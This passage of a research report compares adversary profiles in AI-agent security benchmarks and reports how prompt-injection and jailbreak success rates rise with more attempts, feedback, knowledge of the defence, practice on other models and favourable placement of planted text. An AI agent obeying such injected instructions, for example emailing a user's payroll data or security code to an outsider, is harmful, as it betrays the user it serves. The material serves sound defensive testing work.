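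A true separation needs something that no attacker with the weaker profile can know or do, however clever they are. Phan and Pointcheval's rigged encryption schemes suggest how to build one. Suppose the mail tool sends the payroll sheet only in response to an email that quotes a six-digit code, which the software draws at random for each inbox. When the tool refuses, it writes the correct code in the assistant's log. Team B's attacker sends any email, reads the code in the transcript, quotes it in a second email and wins. The contractor has one attempt and no transcript, and so has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code.

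The opposite happens with a gullible assistant that checks recipients against the staff list on the shared drive. The contractor can edit the list and needs only one email, while Team B's attacker fails whatever the emails contain. Each assistant resists one attacker but not the other, so safety against one profile does not imply safety against the other.

An assistant with both locks withstands both attackers. But 112, a contractor with fifteen tries and access to transcripts, can defeat it by editing the list and then reading the code. Passing tests against two incomparable attackers therefore doesn't guarantee safety against an attacker with both sets of powers.

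*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) describes a protocol with the same structure. One party sends a fresh random number, and the other returns it encrypted under two keys, one after the other. A forger needs both keys, so the protocol is safe if either one stays secret. It therefore has two minimal sets of assumptions, and neither is weaker than the other. Similarly, there may be no single strongest attacker that an assistant withstands, so the result of a graded test could be a list of several.

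The assistants with locks are artificial, but separations also occur between protocols that people designed for use. Basin and Cremers built adversaries from seven rules, most of which reveal one kind of secret each, and ran an automated search for attacks. The search found an attack on a key-exchange protocol called DH-ISO only when the adversary could learn the random numbers generated during a session. It found no attack using those numbers on another protocol, HMQV, but it did find one when the adversary could learn long-term keys after the session had ended.

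Such results are harder to get for a language model because nobody can test every possible attacker. But in the examples with locks, ordinary software does the blocking, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model responds.

### When levels collapse

Some differences between levels give no attacker an advantage. For example, an attacker with only one attempt gets feedback too late to use it, so levels 000, 001 and 002 are equivalent.

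More surprisingly, learning only whether each attempt worked doesn't help with fifteen attempts either, if one success is enough to win. Until the attacker wins, the answer is always "no". A plan such as "after five failures, try a different approach" could have been written in advance as a list of emails. The two lowest levels of feedback therefore collapse into one everywhere, and all three collapse when there is only one attempt. This reduces the 27 profiles to 15. (The signal can still help an attacker who practises on another copy of the assistant, or applies lessons from one inbox to the next.)

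The same argument roughly limits how much extra attempts can help. If no single email works in more than 2% of inboxes, then fifteen emails without transcripts succeed in at most 15 × 2% = 30%. This bound doesn't hold with transcripts. Against the assistant with the six-digit code, one email succeeds once in a million times, but two emails with a transcript always succeed. Phan and Pointcheval give an exact relation for encryption, where non-malleability against n late queries is equivalent to indistinguishability against n + 1.

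Levels can also collapse for one system but stay distinct for others. The defences in *ChronosAttack* stop the attacker from choosing the order, so the fixed and adaptive attackers give the agent the same distribution of inputs. One of these defences reduced the fixed attack's successes from 27 of 30 trials to 0 on Gemini, and from 30 to 0 on Qwen. The two attackers don't need separate grades against an agent with such a defence, but they still do against an undefended one, as the results on Terra showed.

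### A few named profiles

Even 15 profiles are too many for most testers. Basin and Cremers faced a similar problem, since their seven rules allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations. They named ten, basing them on models from earlier research. They note that impossibility results rule out some of the unused combinations, while others seem to have been overlooked.

Agent testers could likewise name a few attackers that real deployments face. Some, such as the contractor, would come from the email assistant's history. Others appear in published threat models. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, the attacker publishes several skills, and one skill gets the agent to write a record that influences the agent when it later follows another skill. Deng and colleagues include a malicious tenant, an authorised user of a shared system who tries to reach other users' data.

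| Profile | Can write | Attempts and feedback | Stronger than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mailer | Email | One attempt, no feedback | None of the others |
| Persistent outsider | Email | Fifteen attempts, with transcripts | Mass mailer |
| Former contractor | Email and shared files | One attempt, no feedback | Mass mailer |
| Skill publisher | Skills that the agent installs | Offline practice with reports, no contact with the victim | None of the others |
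| Malicious tenant | Their own messages to a shared assistant | Many attempts, with replies | None of the others |

Only two of the ten pairs are ordered, and a tester should leave the rest unranked. A finer distinction can add another rung where it matters. For instance, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* has two versions of an outsider who plants text, and the stronger one also knows the defence.

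The buyer can then choose the profiles that apply. A company whose assistant can't install skills can ignore the skill publisher, and one that gives each employee a separate assistant may not need to test against the malicious tenant. If several profiles apply, the tester can sometimes cover them with one stronger attacker. An assistant that withstands a contractor with fifteen attempts and transcripts also withstands the mass mailer, the persistent outsider and the contractor with one attempt. If the assistant fails, the tester has to run the three weaker profiles separately to find out which powers the attacker needed.

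## What do existing agent benchmarks assume about the adversary?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, attacks and checks that anyone can run on an agent. Few agent benchmarks grade each of their attacker's capabilities separately. But the designers have to choose where to place the attack, how many times to run it and what counts as success, and these choices amount to an adversary profile even if the designers never wrote one down.

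### Six benchmarks and their attackers

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that many later papers use or criticise. It assumes an honest user and tests indirect prompt injection through the data that an agent's tools return. InjecAgent, from the same year, tests the same attack more simply. As Debenedetti and colleagues point out, it gives the model a single poisoned tool output, so the model never has to plan or decide which tool to call.

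*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews two benchmarks from 2025 that brought in other attackers. In AgentHarm, the attacker is the user. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has 400 attack tasks in ten scenarios, and its attacks include direct and indirect prompt injection, poisoned memory and backdoors in the agent's planning.

COPEX, the benchmark for models connected to tools through the Model Context Protocol, appeared in 2026. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests attackers, whereas benchmarks usually test agents. The researchers ran four automated red-teaming services against agents in ten open-source applications, including a shopping site, an email assistant and a trading agent.

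| Benchmark | Is the user honest? | What the attacker can write or control | Attempts and feedback | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Yes | One tool output | One prewritten text, no feedback | Black-box |
| AgentDojo | Yes | Marked places in the data that tools return | One prewritten text per test, no feedback | Names of the user and the model (optional) |
| ASB | Depends on the attack | The user's message, tool outputs, memory or the system prompt | Prewritten texts | Part of the system |
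| AgentHarm | No | The user's request | One prewritten request, no feedback | Black-box |
| COPEX | Depends on the attack | One of: the user's task and related content, the client software, the tools and their servers, the network | One fixed scenario, no feedback | Set by the scenario |
| GreyZone | Depends on the scenario | Whatever one role in the application can write, such as product reviews or group messages | Up to ten turns with replies for direct attacks, one text for indirect ones | The goal and the permitted actions |

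Baek and colleagues label both AgentDojo and AgentHarm black-box, although one attacker is an outsider and the other is the user.

A single score for a benchmark with several attackers can also mislead. COPEX's mean attack success rate was 64.4% across nine models and 25 types of attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, at 44.3%. But Opus 4.7's results varied by attack: none of the 15 trials with instructions planted in a file succeeded, while all 15 with a redirected network connection did, because the model can't see the connection. The first result matters to someone worried about emails from outsiders, although 15 trials built from five scenarios are too few to show that the model is safe.

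### An honest user: AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. In each setting, every pairing of a user task with an attacker goal is one test. The office has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, Slack has 21 and 5, the travel agency has 20 and 7, and the bank has 16 and 9, for a total of 629 tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the current number as over 900.

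In one test, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and the attacker wants the agent to email them a security code from the user's inbox. Before the run, the software puts the attacker's text in marked places, such as the body of an email. Afterwards, a short program inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether it sent the code to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

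AgentDojo's main attack succeeded in 47.7% of tests on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The weakest of the four attack texts compared succeeded in only 3.7%, though all four require the same access. An AgentDojo score therefore means little unless the tester says which attack produced it.

The main attack uses the names of the user and the model, so Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much knowing them helps. The attack success rate was 45.8% with neither name and 47.7% with both. The margin of error on the main result is about four percentage points, so the true gain could be zero. A wrong name, however, cut the rate to about 23%. An attacker who isn't sure of the names does better to leave them out, and an adversary hierarchy hardly needs a separate level for knowing them.

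Debenedetti and colleagues also describe an adaptive attacker, which succeeds on a test if any of the four texts works. This attacker never sees a response or rewrites a text, so it is a static attacker with four attempts. The paper reports a gain of about ten percentage points from the extra texts. That fits the 47.7% in its main results, but another of its tables lists 57.7% for the best single text, which would leave no gain.

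A low ASR on AgentDojo can also mean that the agent is not very capable. The attack succeeded in 1% of tests on Command R+, which completed only 25% of the user tasks when there was no attack. More capable models were generally easier to attack, probably because a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even after accepting it. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains, testers can check whether an agent is able to do the attacker's task by giving it that task as an ordinary user request.

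### A malicious user: AgentHarm

AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories of harm, or 440 with variations. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a model that screens an agent's actions, uses both AgentDojo and AgentHarm in its evaluation. It describes AgentHarm's tasks as explicitly malicious, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The attacker only writes the request, and the agent either refuses or starts the task, which takes it several steps.

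Two hypothetical assistants show why scores on AgentDojo and AgentHarm can't be compared. Assistant A does whatever its user asks and ignores every instruction it finds in emails, files or web pages. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo is 0%, but it tries to complete every harmful task on AgentHarm. Assistant B refuses anything that looks harmful, whoever asks for it, but follows any harmless-looking instruction it reads. It does well on AgentHarm and badly on AgentDojo, where many of the attacker's goals, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris, would be fine if the user had requested them.

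Each assistant is what cryptographers call a separation, an example that meets one security definition but not another. Resisting AgentDojo's attacker doesn't imply resisting AgentHarm's, or the reverse, so neither benchmark is a harder version of the other.

Now suppose a third assistant has an ASR of 10% on both. On AgentDojo, a stranger's attack succeeded in about 63 of 629 tests, each during an innocent user's task. On AgentHarm, the assistant completed 11 of 110 harmful tasks for users who wanted the harm. An average of the two rates wouldn't describe any attacker. The AgentDojo failures call for a better way to tell whose instructions count, and the AgentHarm failures call for better judgement about what to refuse.

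An assistant that refused every request would get a perfect security score on both benchmarks, but the refusals would show up in AgentDojo's results, which also include how many of the user's tasks the agent completed, with and without an attack.

### Rules on paper and rules in the software

Some limits on the attacker come from an explicit threat model. Birhan and colleagues specify that COPEX's attacker can't change the model's weights or system prompt, and each scenario includes a description of the attacker's capability and the condition for success.

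GreyZone is closer to a security game. Each scenario specifies an application and its starting state, a security policy, the violation the attacker wants, the attacker's role and permitted actions, and a program that checks the outcome. In one scenario, the attacker is a seller on a shopping site who can post a product review but can't see anyone's orders. A customer asks their shopping agent to look through the reviews and summarise their recent orders. The seller wins if the agent emails them the customer's data. None of the four red-teaming services achieved this in three runs each.

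Other, easily missed limits come from the harness, the software that sets up and runs each test. The most important is probably how the attacker's text reaches the agent. AgentDojo's code looks up which tools the user's task requires and puts the attacker's text where those tools will return it, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

An agent might read a real outsider's email less often. If the email came up in only one of every ten requests, an ASR of 47.7% when the agent reads it would be about 4.8% per request, though an email that stays in the inbox could still come up in later requests. Birhan and colleagues make the same caveat about COPEX, whose ASR measures what happens after an attack has arrived. GreyZone's harness also helps the seller by publishing the review, and the customer's request sends the agent to read it.

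AgentDojo's harness also lets the attacker write text of any length, but not choose where it appears in a tool's output. In the Slack tests, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker's text made up a large share of what the tools returned. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest limiting the text's length to make the attacker more realistic. Text near the end of a tool's output worked best, with success rates of up to 70%. A real attacker could sometimes arrange this placement, for instance if the tool sorts messages by date.

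AgentDojo resets the agent after each user task, which favours one of the defences it tests. This defence makes the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, then removes its access to the rest. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacker needs the agent to send or change something. But Debenedetti and colleagues point out that if the user gave the agent several tasks in a row, an injection could take effect later, during a task that needed the right tools. The 7.5% therefore depends on the reset between tasks, which is not part of the defence.

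The harness also determines what counts as a win and what counts as a trial. GreyZone counts any partial leak as a win. In one scenario the agent must protect four credentials, and every successful attack leaked exactly one. Zhou and colleagues excluded ten invalid or incomplete runs from their results, whereas Birhan and colleagues counted 25 trials that ended in a provider's error as failed attacks. Counting those errors as failures changes COPEX's overall rate by less than a percentage point, but the same choice could matter in a small test.

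### Why designers limit the attacker

The simplest reason to allow the attacker only one attempt is cost. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 tests on GPT-4o costs about $35. That would rise to $525 with fifteen attempts per test and $7,000 with 200, if the attacker used every attempt. Birhan and colleagues spent $59.75 on 2,625 trials with seven commercial models, or about two cents per trial. At these prices, a university group that wants to test ten models with five defences has good reason to stop at one attempt, but a company about to sell an agent to thousands of businesses does not.

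Benchmarks also need repeatable runs. Because an attack can change stored data and affect later runs, Zhou and colleagues restore a saved copy of each application before every attempt. This makes the runs comparable but hides delayed harm. In one scenario, an ordinary member of a group chat tries to corrupt a company's knowledge base, and the attack succeeded in 10 of 12 runs across the four services. The next reset removed the false entries, so the test did not measure how they would have affected the next employee who asked a question.

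Designers also hold some parts of a test constant so that they can compare the effects of changing another. Birhan and colleagues argue that a test of a finished product measures its system prompt, guardrails and other software along with the model, so the result may not apply to another product with the same model. They change only the model and keep everything around it constant. Zhou and colleagues keep the agents constant and change the attacker.

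GreyZone's results therefore show how much attackers with the same profile can differ. The four services each succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of runs. Each service had three runs per scenario, and the two that succeeded in the most scenarios each did so at least once in 15 of the 46 (33%), while the four services together succeeded in 18 (39%). If a profile's strength is the success rate of the best attacker who has it, 39% is a better lower bound than 25%, although it required twelve runs per scenario, and in four of the 18 scenarios only one of those runs succeeded.

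Even 39% could be far too low, because a real attacker might have a skilled person or a model less likely to refuse writing the attacks. The services wrote theirs with GPT models, partly because some newer models may refuse to produce attacks. The agents under attack ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which weren't the strongest models available either.

It is hard to make benchmark scores comparable and attackers realistic at the same time. If every agent faces the same text, the scores are easy to compare, but developers can build a defence that stops that text and little else. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo with this problem in mind, so researchers can plug in new attacks. Each attack is a small function that receives the attacker's goal and returns the text for each marked place. The function returns all the text before the agent starts, so an attacker who reacts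 to the agent needs extra software around the function.

### What the cross-benchmark reviews found

Wang and colleagues compared five prompt-injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent, and found that all five use attack texts written from templates. But 14 of the 37 attack papers in their review optimise the text automatically. A defence can therefore do well on all five benchmarks without being tested against optimised attacks. The attacks in six of the 14 papers need the model's weights, so an outsider couldn't use them directly on a closed model. Wang and colleagues also label AgentDojo and ASB "multi-turn", which means that the agent takes several steps and doesn't imply that the attacker gets a second move.

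They also argue that benchmark tasks are too self-contained, because the user's request already contains everything the agent needs to know. A defence can then ignore whatever the tools return without making the agent worse at the task. This criticism is too strong for AgentDojo, where one user asks the agent to pay a bill whose details are in a file. But AgentDojo's attacks mostly plant instructions for a separate task and don't alter the bill.

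To find out whether this matters, Wang and colleagues wrote their own benchmark and tried eight defences with GPT-4o mini. Two of the strongest nearly eliminated attacks that switch the agent to a forbidden tool, but did little against attacks that change a value the agent has to copy from a document, such as an account number. With one of the two, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* uses alongside AgentDojo, includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't pass by ignoring everyone except the user.

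Chu found that none of ten benchmarks in the April 2026 survey tests attacks whose harm comes in a later session or attacks that lie dormant in the model. The finding is less striking because one of the ten has no attacker and another tests models without tools. It also no longer holds for the field as a whole. Baek and colleagues include AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark with 644 attack cases, some of which plant a malicious memory and exploit it in a later scenario. Still, they found that cross-session attacks received less coverage than immediate ones in the studies they reviewed.

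Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting an attack and checking for its effects. For the email assistant, that could mean five unrelated sessions between saving an outsider's note and the next request that involves the payroll sheet. Chu also criticises most evaluations for using a fixed attack and for not reporting how often a defence blocks legitimate actions. A defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of normal behaviour would be useless in most offices.

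Baek and colleagues are more concerned with what the word "success" covers. They distinguish three levels:

- **Model compromise:** the attack changes the model's response.
- **Agent compromise:** the attack changes the agent's goal, plan, stored state or chosen action.
- **System impact:** the attack causes an unauthorised or harmful change that a tester can verify.

Suppose an outsider's email persuades the assistant to send them the payroll sheet, but the company's mail server blocks the message. The attack has compromised the model and the agent but has not affected the system. It counts as a success if the tester reads the assistant's tool calls, but as a failure if the tester checks the outsider's inbox. InjecAgent uses the first kind of check, based on which function the model calls. AgentDojo and GreyZone check the state of the accounts or the application afterwards. In *AgentSecBench*'s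 instruction game, the attack succeeds if a marker appears in the response.

COPEX gives some idea of how much the method of checking matters. Birhan and colleagues scored the same six attacks on four models in two ways. Programs that looked for specific events in the logs gave a mean ASR of 76.7%, and a language model that judged whether the attacker had achieved the aim gave 83.3%. With 120 runs for each method, the gap is eight runs, so its exact size is uncertain. The judge isn't a perfect standard either. A second language model agreed with it on 84.2% of the trials they both scored, which came from the main benchmark and other experiments.

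A clearly described attacker can still be unlikely. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, rated 85 papers on agent security. The papers averaged 4.1 out of 5 for the clarity of their threat models but only 2.9 for real-world applicability. The ratings are subjective, but they fit the benchmarks here. AgentDojo's attacker is easy to describe, but the benchmark's harness puts the attacker's text in front of the agent every time, and no real attacker has that advantage.

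### Developers' own tests

Model developers choose their attackers as freely as academics do. Anthropic's coding test allows 200 attempts per scenario, a far larger interaction budget than that of any benchmark in the table. OpenAI uses known attacks, which suggests a static attacker.

The public benchmark Meta used had 97 tasks, the same number as the user tasks in the original AgentDojo. If they are the same tasks, Meta's attacker probably had one prewritten text per test, and the score depends heavily on which text Meta chose.

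## How much do results change when the adversary gains a capability?

A tester can measure the effect of a capability by running one system against two attackers who differ only in that capability. Few published experiments do this. Most give the second attacker several capabilities at once, as in the step from S0 to S2 in the sandbox document. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 include enough control runs to separate some of the effects.

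### One attempt or fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) sets language models against each other in a benchmark called Security Arena. In each of its 21 scenarios, the defending model has a task, such as assessing vendors or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacking model controls some of the text that the defender reads. A program checks the defender's answer for a forbidden result, such as another user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each of the nine pairings played five battles per scenario, for a total of 945.

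A battle ends when the attacker wins or after 15 rounds. After each round, the attacker sees the defender's reply and feedback from the checking program. The defender starts each round in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier rounds. This attacker is much like Team B's, which also gets 15 tries and sees the result of each. The table gives the share of battles the attackers had won after a given number of rounds.

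| Rounds | Opus defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test with one attempt would have made all three models look almost perfectly safe. But the first row may overstate their safety, because Jain and colleagues calculated it by cutting the same battles off after one round, and an attacker designed to win on its first attempt might have opened differently. More rounds would probably have raised the rate in the last row, since the overall rate was still rising at round 15. The defenders also had no tools, so a win means the attacker got a forbidden answer, not a harmful action.

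### Does repetition explain the rise?

An attacker who learns nothing also benefits from fifteen tries. The attackers won none of their 315 first rounds against Opus, but their true success rate could still be as high as about 0.95% per round (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker with fifteen independent tries would win 1 − (1 − 0.0095)^15 of the battles, or about 13%. The observed rates were lower, at 7.9% against Opus and 9.5% against GPT-5.4, so the rise in the table doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything.

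The 13% estimate is on the high side because it assumes that every scenario is equally hard, and extra tries help less when difficulty varies. In January 2025, CAISI measured the effect of repetition alone by making five kinds of attack 25 times each on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would succeed practically every time. CAISI also found that some of the five attacks succeeded far more often than others, which probably explains why the rate reached only 80%.

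The timing of the wins in Security Arena is better evidence against repetition. If the attackers had only been repeating themselves, wins would have been most common in round 1, because fewer battles are still running in each later round. Round 1 would then have produced at least a third of the wins in the first three rounds, but it produced 3 of 35. If the attackers were only repeating themselves, the chance of so few would be less than one in a thousand. They must have done something different after round 1, although they may have opened cautiously and then escalated regardless of what the defender said.

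Jain and colleagues also tested this directly on three scenarios, comparing attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies with attackers who could see neither. Both had fifteen attempts per battle. The attackers with a history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without won none of 36. In two of the 13 wins, the defender had approved code after the attacker repaired it, which arguably isn't a failure. Excluding those leaves 11 wins. With 36 battles, the true win rate without a history could still be nearly 10%, but repeated attempts alone clearly can't account for most of the wins.

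The benefit of a history depended heavily on the attacker. With a history and the same adversary profile, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles, while GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the attackers without a history could see neither the replies nor their own earlier messages. Such an attacker may write nearly the same message fifteen times. A real outsider remembers what they sent and could prepare fifteen different emails in advance. A third group that could see its own earlier messages but not the replies would have shown how much of the gain came from feedback.

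### When the defender remembers too

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues gave the defender a memory of earlier rounds. Opus attacked all three models on three scenarios, with 54 battles per condition. They also varied whether the attacker's instructions assumed a fresh session in every round or one continuing conversation.

| Attacker's instructions assume | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
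|---|---|---|
| Fresh sessions | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| One continuing conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

With the first set of instructions, memory cut the ASR from 57.4% to 31.5%, probably because a defender with a memory also sees the suspicious failed attempts, which Pfister and colleagues used in their session rule. Almost all of the reduction came from the scenario in which the defender extracts tasks from a meeting transcript, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 in the scenario with another user's password, and stayed at 5 in the scenario where the defender decides whether to accept a conference paper.

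Adding memory changes the system but not the attacker's powers. In both conditions, the attacker writes to the same place, sees the same feedback, has the same instructions and gets fifteen tries. The two rates therefore describe two systems that a company could deploy, each facing the same attacker. However, if outsiders can start a new session whenever they like, they can choose to face the version without memory, so a tester has to find out who can reset the session.

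The second row shows how much a measured rate can depend on the attacker's instructions. Against the defender without memory, incorrect instructions cut the ASR from 57.4% to 3.7%, a bigger change than memory made. Against the defender with memory, the attacker did worse with correct instructions (14.8%) than with incorrect ones (31.5%). An ideal attacker would not do worse with true information, because it could ignore it. This attacker apparently followed its correct instructions into a less effective strategy, though with 54 battles per condition some of the gap could be due to chance.

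### Larger budgets for malicious users

The interaction budget also matters when the attacker is the user, but only for some attack methods. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five published jailbreak methods on the same 159 harmful requests to chatbots. In the generous setting, each method used its original design and had up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the strict setting, each had at most 10 exchanges, with three retries per turn and no restarts.

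Each method also came with its own automated judge to decide whether the chatbot had complied. Zhang, Wei and colleagues scored the results again and counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the rates against GPT-5:

| Method | Own judge, 50 exchanges | Own judge, 10 exchanges | All three judges, 50 exchanges | All three judges, 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
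| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

Under the strict budget, the success rates of CoA, ActorBreaker and XTeaming fell by 20 to 35 percentage points, as scored by each attack's own judge. All three rely on backtracking or restarting with a new approach. Crescendo follows one fixed strategy, and its success rate didn't fall, so a tester who had used only Crescendo might have concluded that the budget doesn't matter.

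The choice of judge could matter more than the budget. FITD's success rate fell by less than 6 points with four-fifths fewer exchanges, but by 59 points when the other judges also had to agree. The strict setting reduced exchanges, retries and restarts together, so the budget comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one capability. The tests used chatbots without tools, so the figures may not carry over to agents.

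*MultiBreak* (2026) tests the effect of the number of turns more directly by comparing single prompts with conversations that had the same harmful goals. The conversations worked better, and the gap grew with their length. But the paper used a separate program to write the single prompts and grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful attack had needed, so the gap could come from differences in the prompts as well as from the extra turns.

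### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The largest increases come from attackers who know which defence they face. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR above 90% against most of twelve published defences. Earlier reports had put the ASR near zero for most of them. Two of the defences change the prompt, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks had an ASR as low as 1% against these two, but an automated search that revised its attacks after each result exceeded 95% against both. Against a model trained to resist injections, the ASR rose from 2% to 96%.

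The attackers in these comparisons gained nearly every capability at once: feedback, many attempts, a lot of computing power and, in many cases, a description of the defence. Nasr and colleagues did this deliberately to test whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their results show that a low ASR on static attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against stronger attackers, but they don't show which capability made the difference.

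One of the twelve, called MELON, allows a cleaner comparison. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The automated search already reached an ASR of 76% without knowing about MELON, and full knowledge of how it works raised this by 19 percentage points, to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to compare defences, because they tested each defence on benchmarks suited to it, with the attack they thought most likely to work. For example, the 98% against one defence comes from harmful requests to a chatbot, while the 96% above comes from text planted in an agent's data. Even the automated search wasn't the strongest attacker available. On a selected set of challenges it succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a human red-teaming competition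 together succeeded on all of them.

CAISI's 2025 tests show that practising on a model beforehand can make an attack more successful, even if the attack doesn't change during the live attempt. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them unchanged on other office tasks. The strongest existing attack, also a fixed text, succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking settings, which they weren't designed for.

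### Fixed and adapted attacks on web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of attacker on agents that browse the web. The attacker puts a pop-up on a page the agent visits and wins if the agent downloads a file, types into a fake sign-in form or grants a permission. The fixed attacker uses a standard pop-up. The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and can revise the pop-up in up to ten practice rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times, so the rates below are per run and exclude the practice rounds.

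The experiments tested browser-use agents, which receive screenshots and a list of the page's buttons and links, and computer-use agents, which receive only screenshots. Both ran on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
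| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Average success rates under adaptive attack were high, mostly because the fixed pop-ups already worked. With no defence, the fixed pop-ups succeeded in 89.3% of browser-use runs and 92.0% of computer-use runs, and most defences hardly changed these rates. Adaptation made a large difference only against defences that had worked on the fixed pop-ups. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, stopped most of the fixed pop-ups but few of the adapted ones.

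Switching to a newer fixed attack can raise the success rate more than adapting the attack does. Against a detector called WARD-0.8B, fixed pop-ups from an older benchmark never succeeded on the browser-use agent, while the new fixed pop-ups succeeded in 88.7% of runs and the adapted ones in 95.4%. Both fixed attackers get one prewritten attempt without knowing the defence, so the jump from 0% to 88.7% mostly reflects better attacks, though part of it may come from differences between the two sets of pages and the actions they demand. Knowledge of the defence and practice added the last 7 points.

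### Practising on a different model

An attacker who can't practise on the target may be able to practise on something similar. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues reused adapted pages that had worked on Qwen, unchanged, on agents running two other models behind the same defences. The pages succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs, depending on the model and the type of agent.

These rates overstate what practice achieves, because the researchers kept only pages that had succeeded at least twice in three runs on Qwen. The two other models may also be easy targets. The same pages succeeded against one of them, Gemma, about as often when it had no defence. The results also lack a baseline for how often the standard pop-ups would have succeeded against the defended versions of these models.

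Attacks transferred much less often in Security Arena. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 winning sequences of messages, three times each against every defender. The sequences won 67% of the replays against the model they had beaten before and 12% against the others. Even against the same model, then, the same messages failed a third of the time.

Attacks transferred better in one direction than the other. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 won 26 of 36 replays against Gemini, but those that had beaten Gemini won only 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4. CAISI reports the same pattern from the competition with 13 models, where attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. This would make a robust model the best one for an adversary to practise on, but the pattern doesn't always hold. Opus had the lowest ASR in Security Arena, and the sequences that beat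 it won only 3 of 36 replays against Gemini.

### Position, skill and compute

There is much less evidence on how results change with where the attacker can write. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which the attacker could add text to one of the tool outputs given to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when the text was in the first output, 4 of 20 in the second, 2 of 20 in the third, and never in the fourth or fifth. The paper describes only the first three positions as "within-sequence", so the agent may not have reached the text in the last two.

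If this holds for other agents, an outsider whose email is the first thing the assistant reads is more dangerous than one whose email comes up after several other tool calls. A profile that lists only "email" would not distinguish between them. With 20 trials per position on one small model, the experiment can establish little more than that position matters, and it never gave the attacker a second channel.

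Security Arena compares skill fairly directly, because its three attacking models had the same powers and faced the same defenders. Opus won 16.8% of its battles, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. Jain and colleagues also ran a public competition in which participants wrote attack and defence programs around the same small open model. The best and worst attack programs differed by 23 percentage points. Both the model's ability and the program around it are therefore part of what a tester would call skill.

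The effect of compute is harder to isolate. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied an adversary who owns an AI agent and wants to make it better at hacking. The adversary had eight hours on an H100, a graphics processor used for AI, at a cost of less than $36. On its first try, the original agent solved 58% of 36 test puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The best improvement raised performance to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

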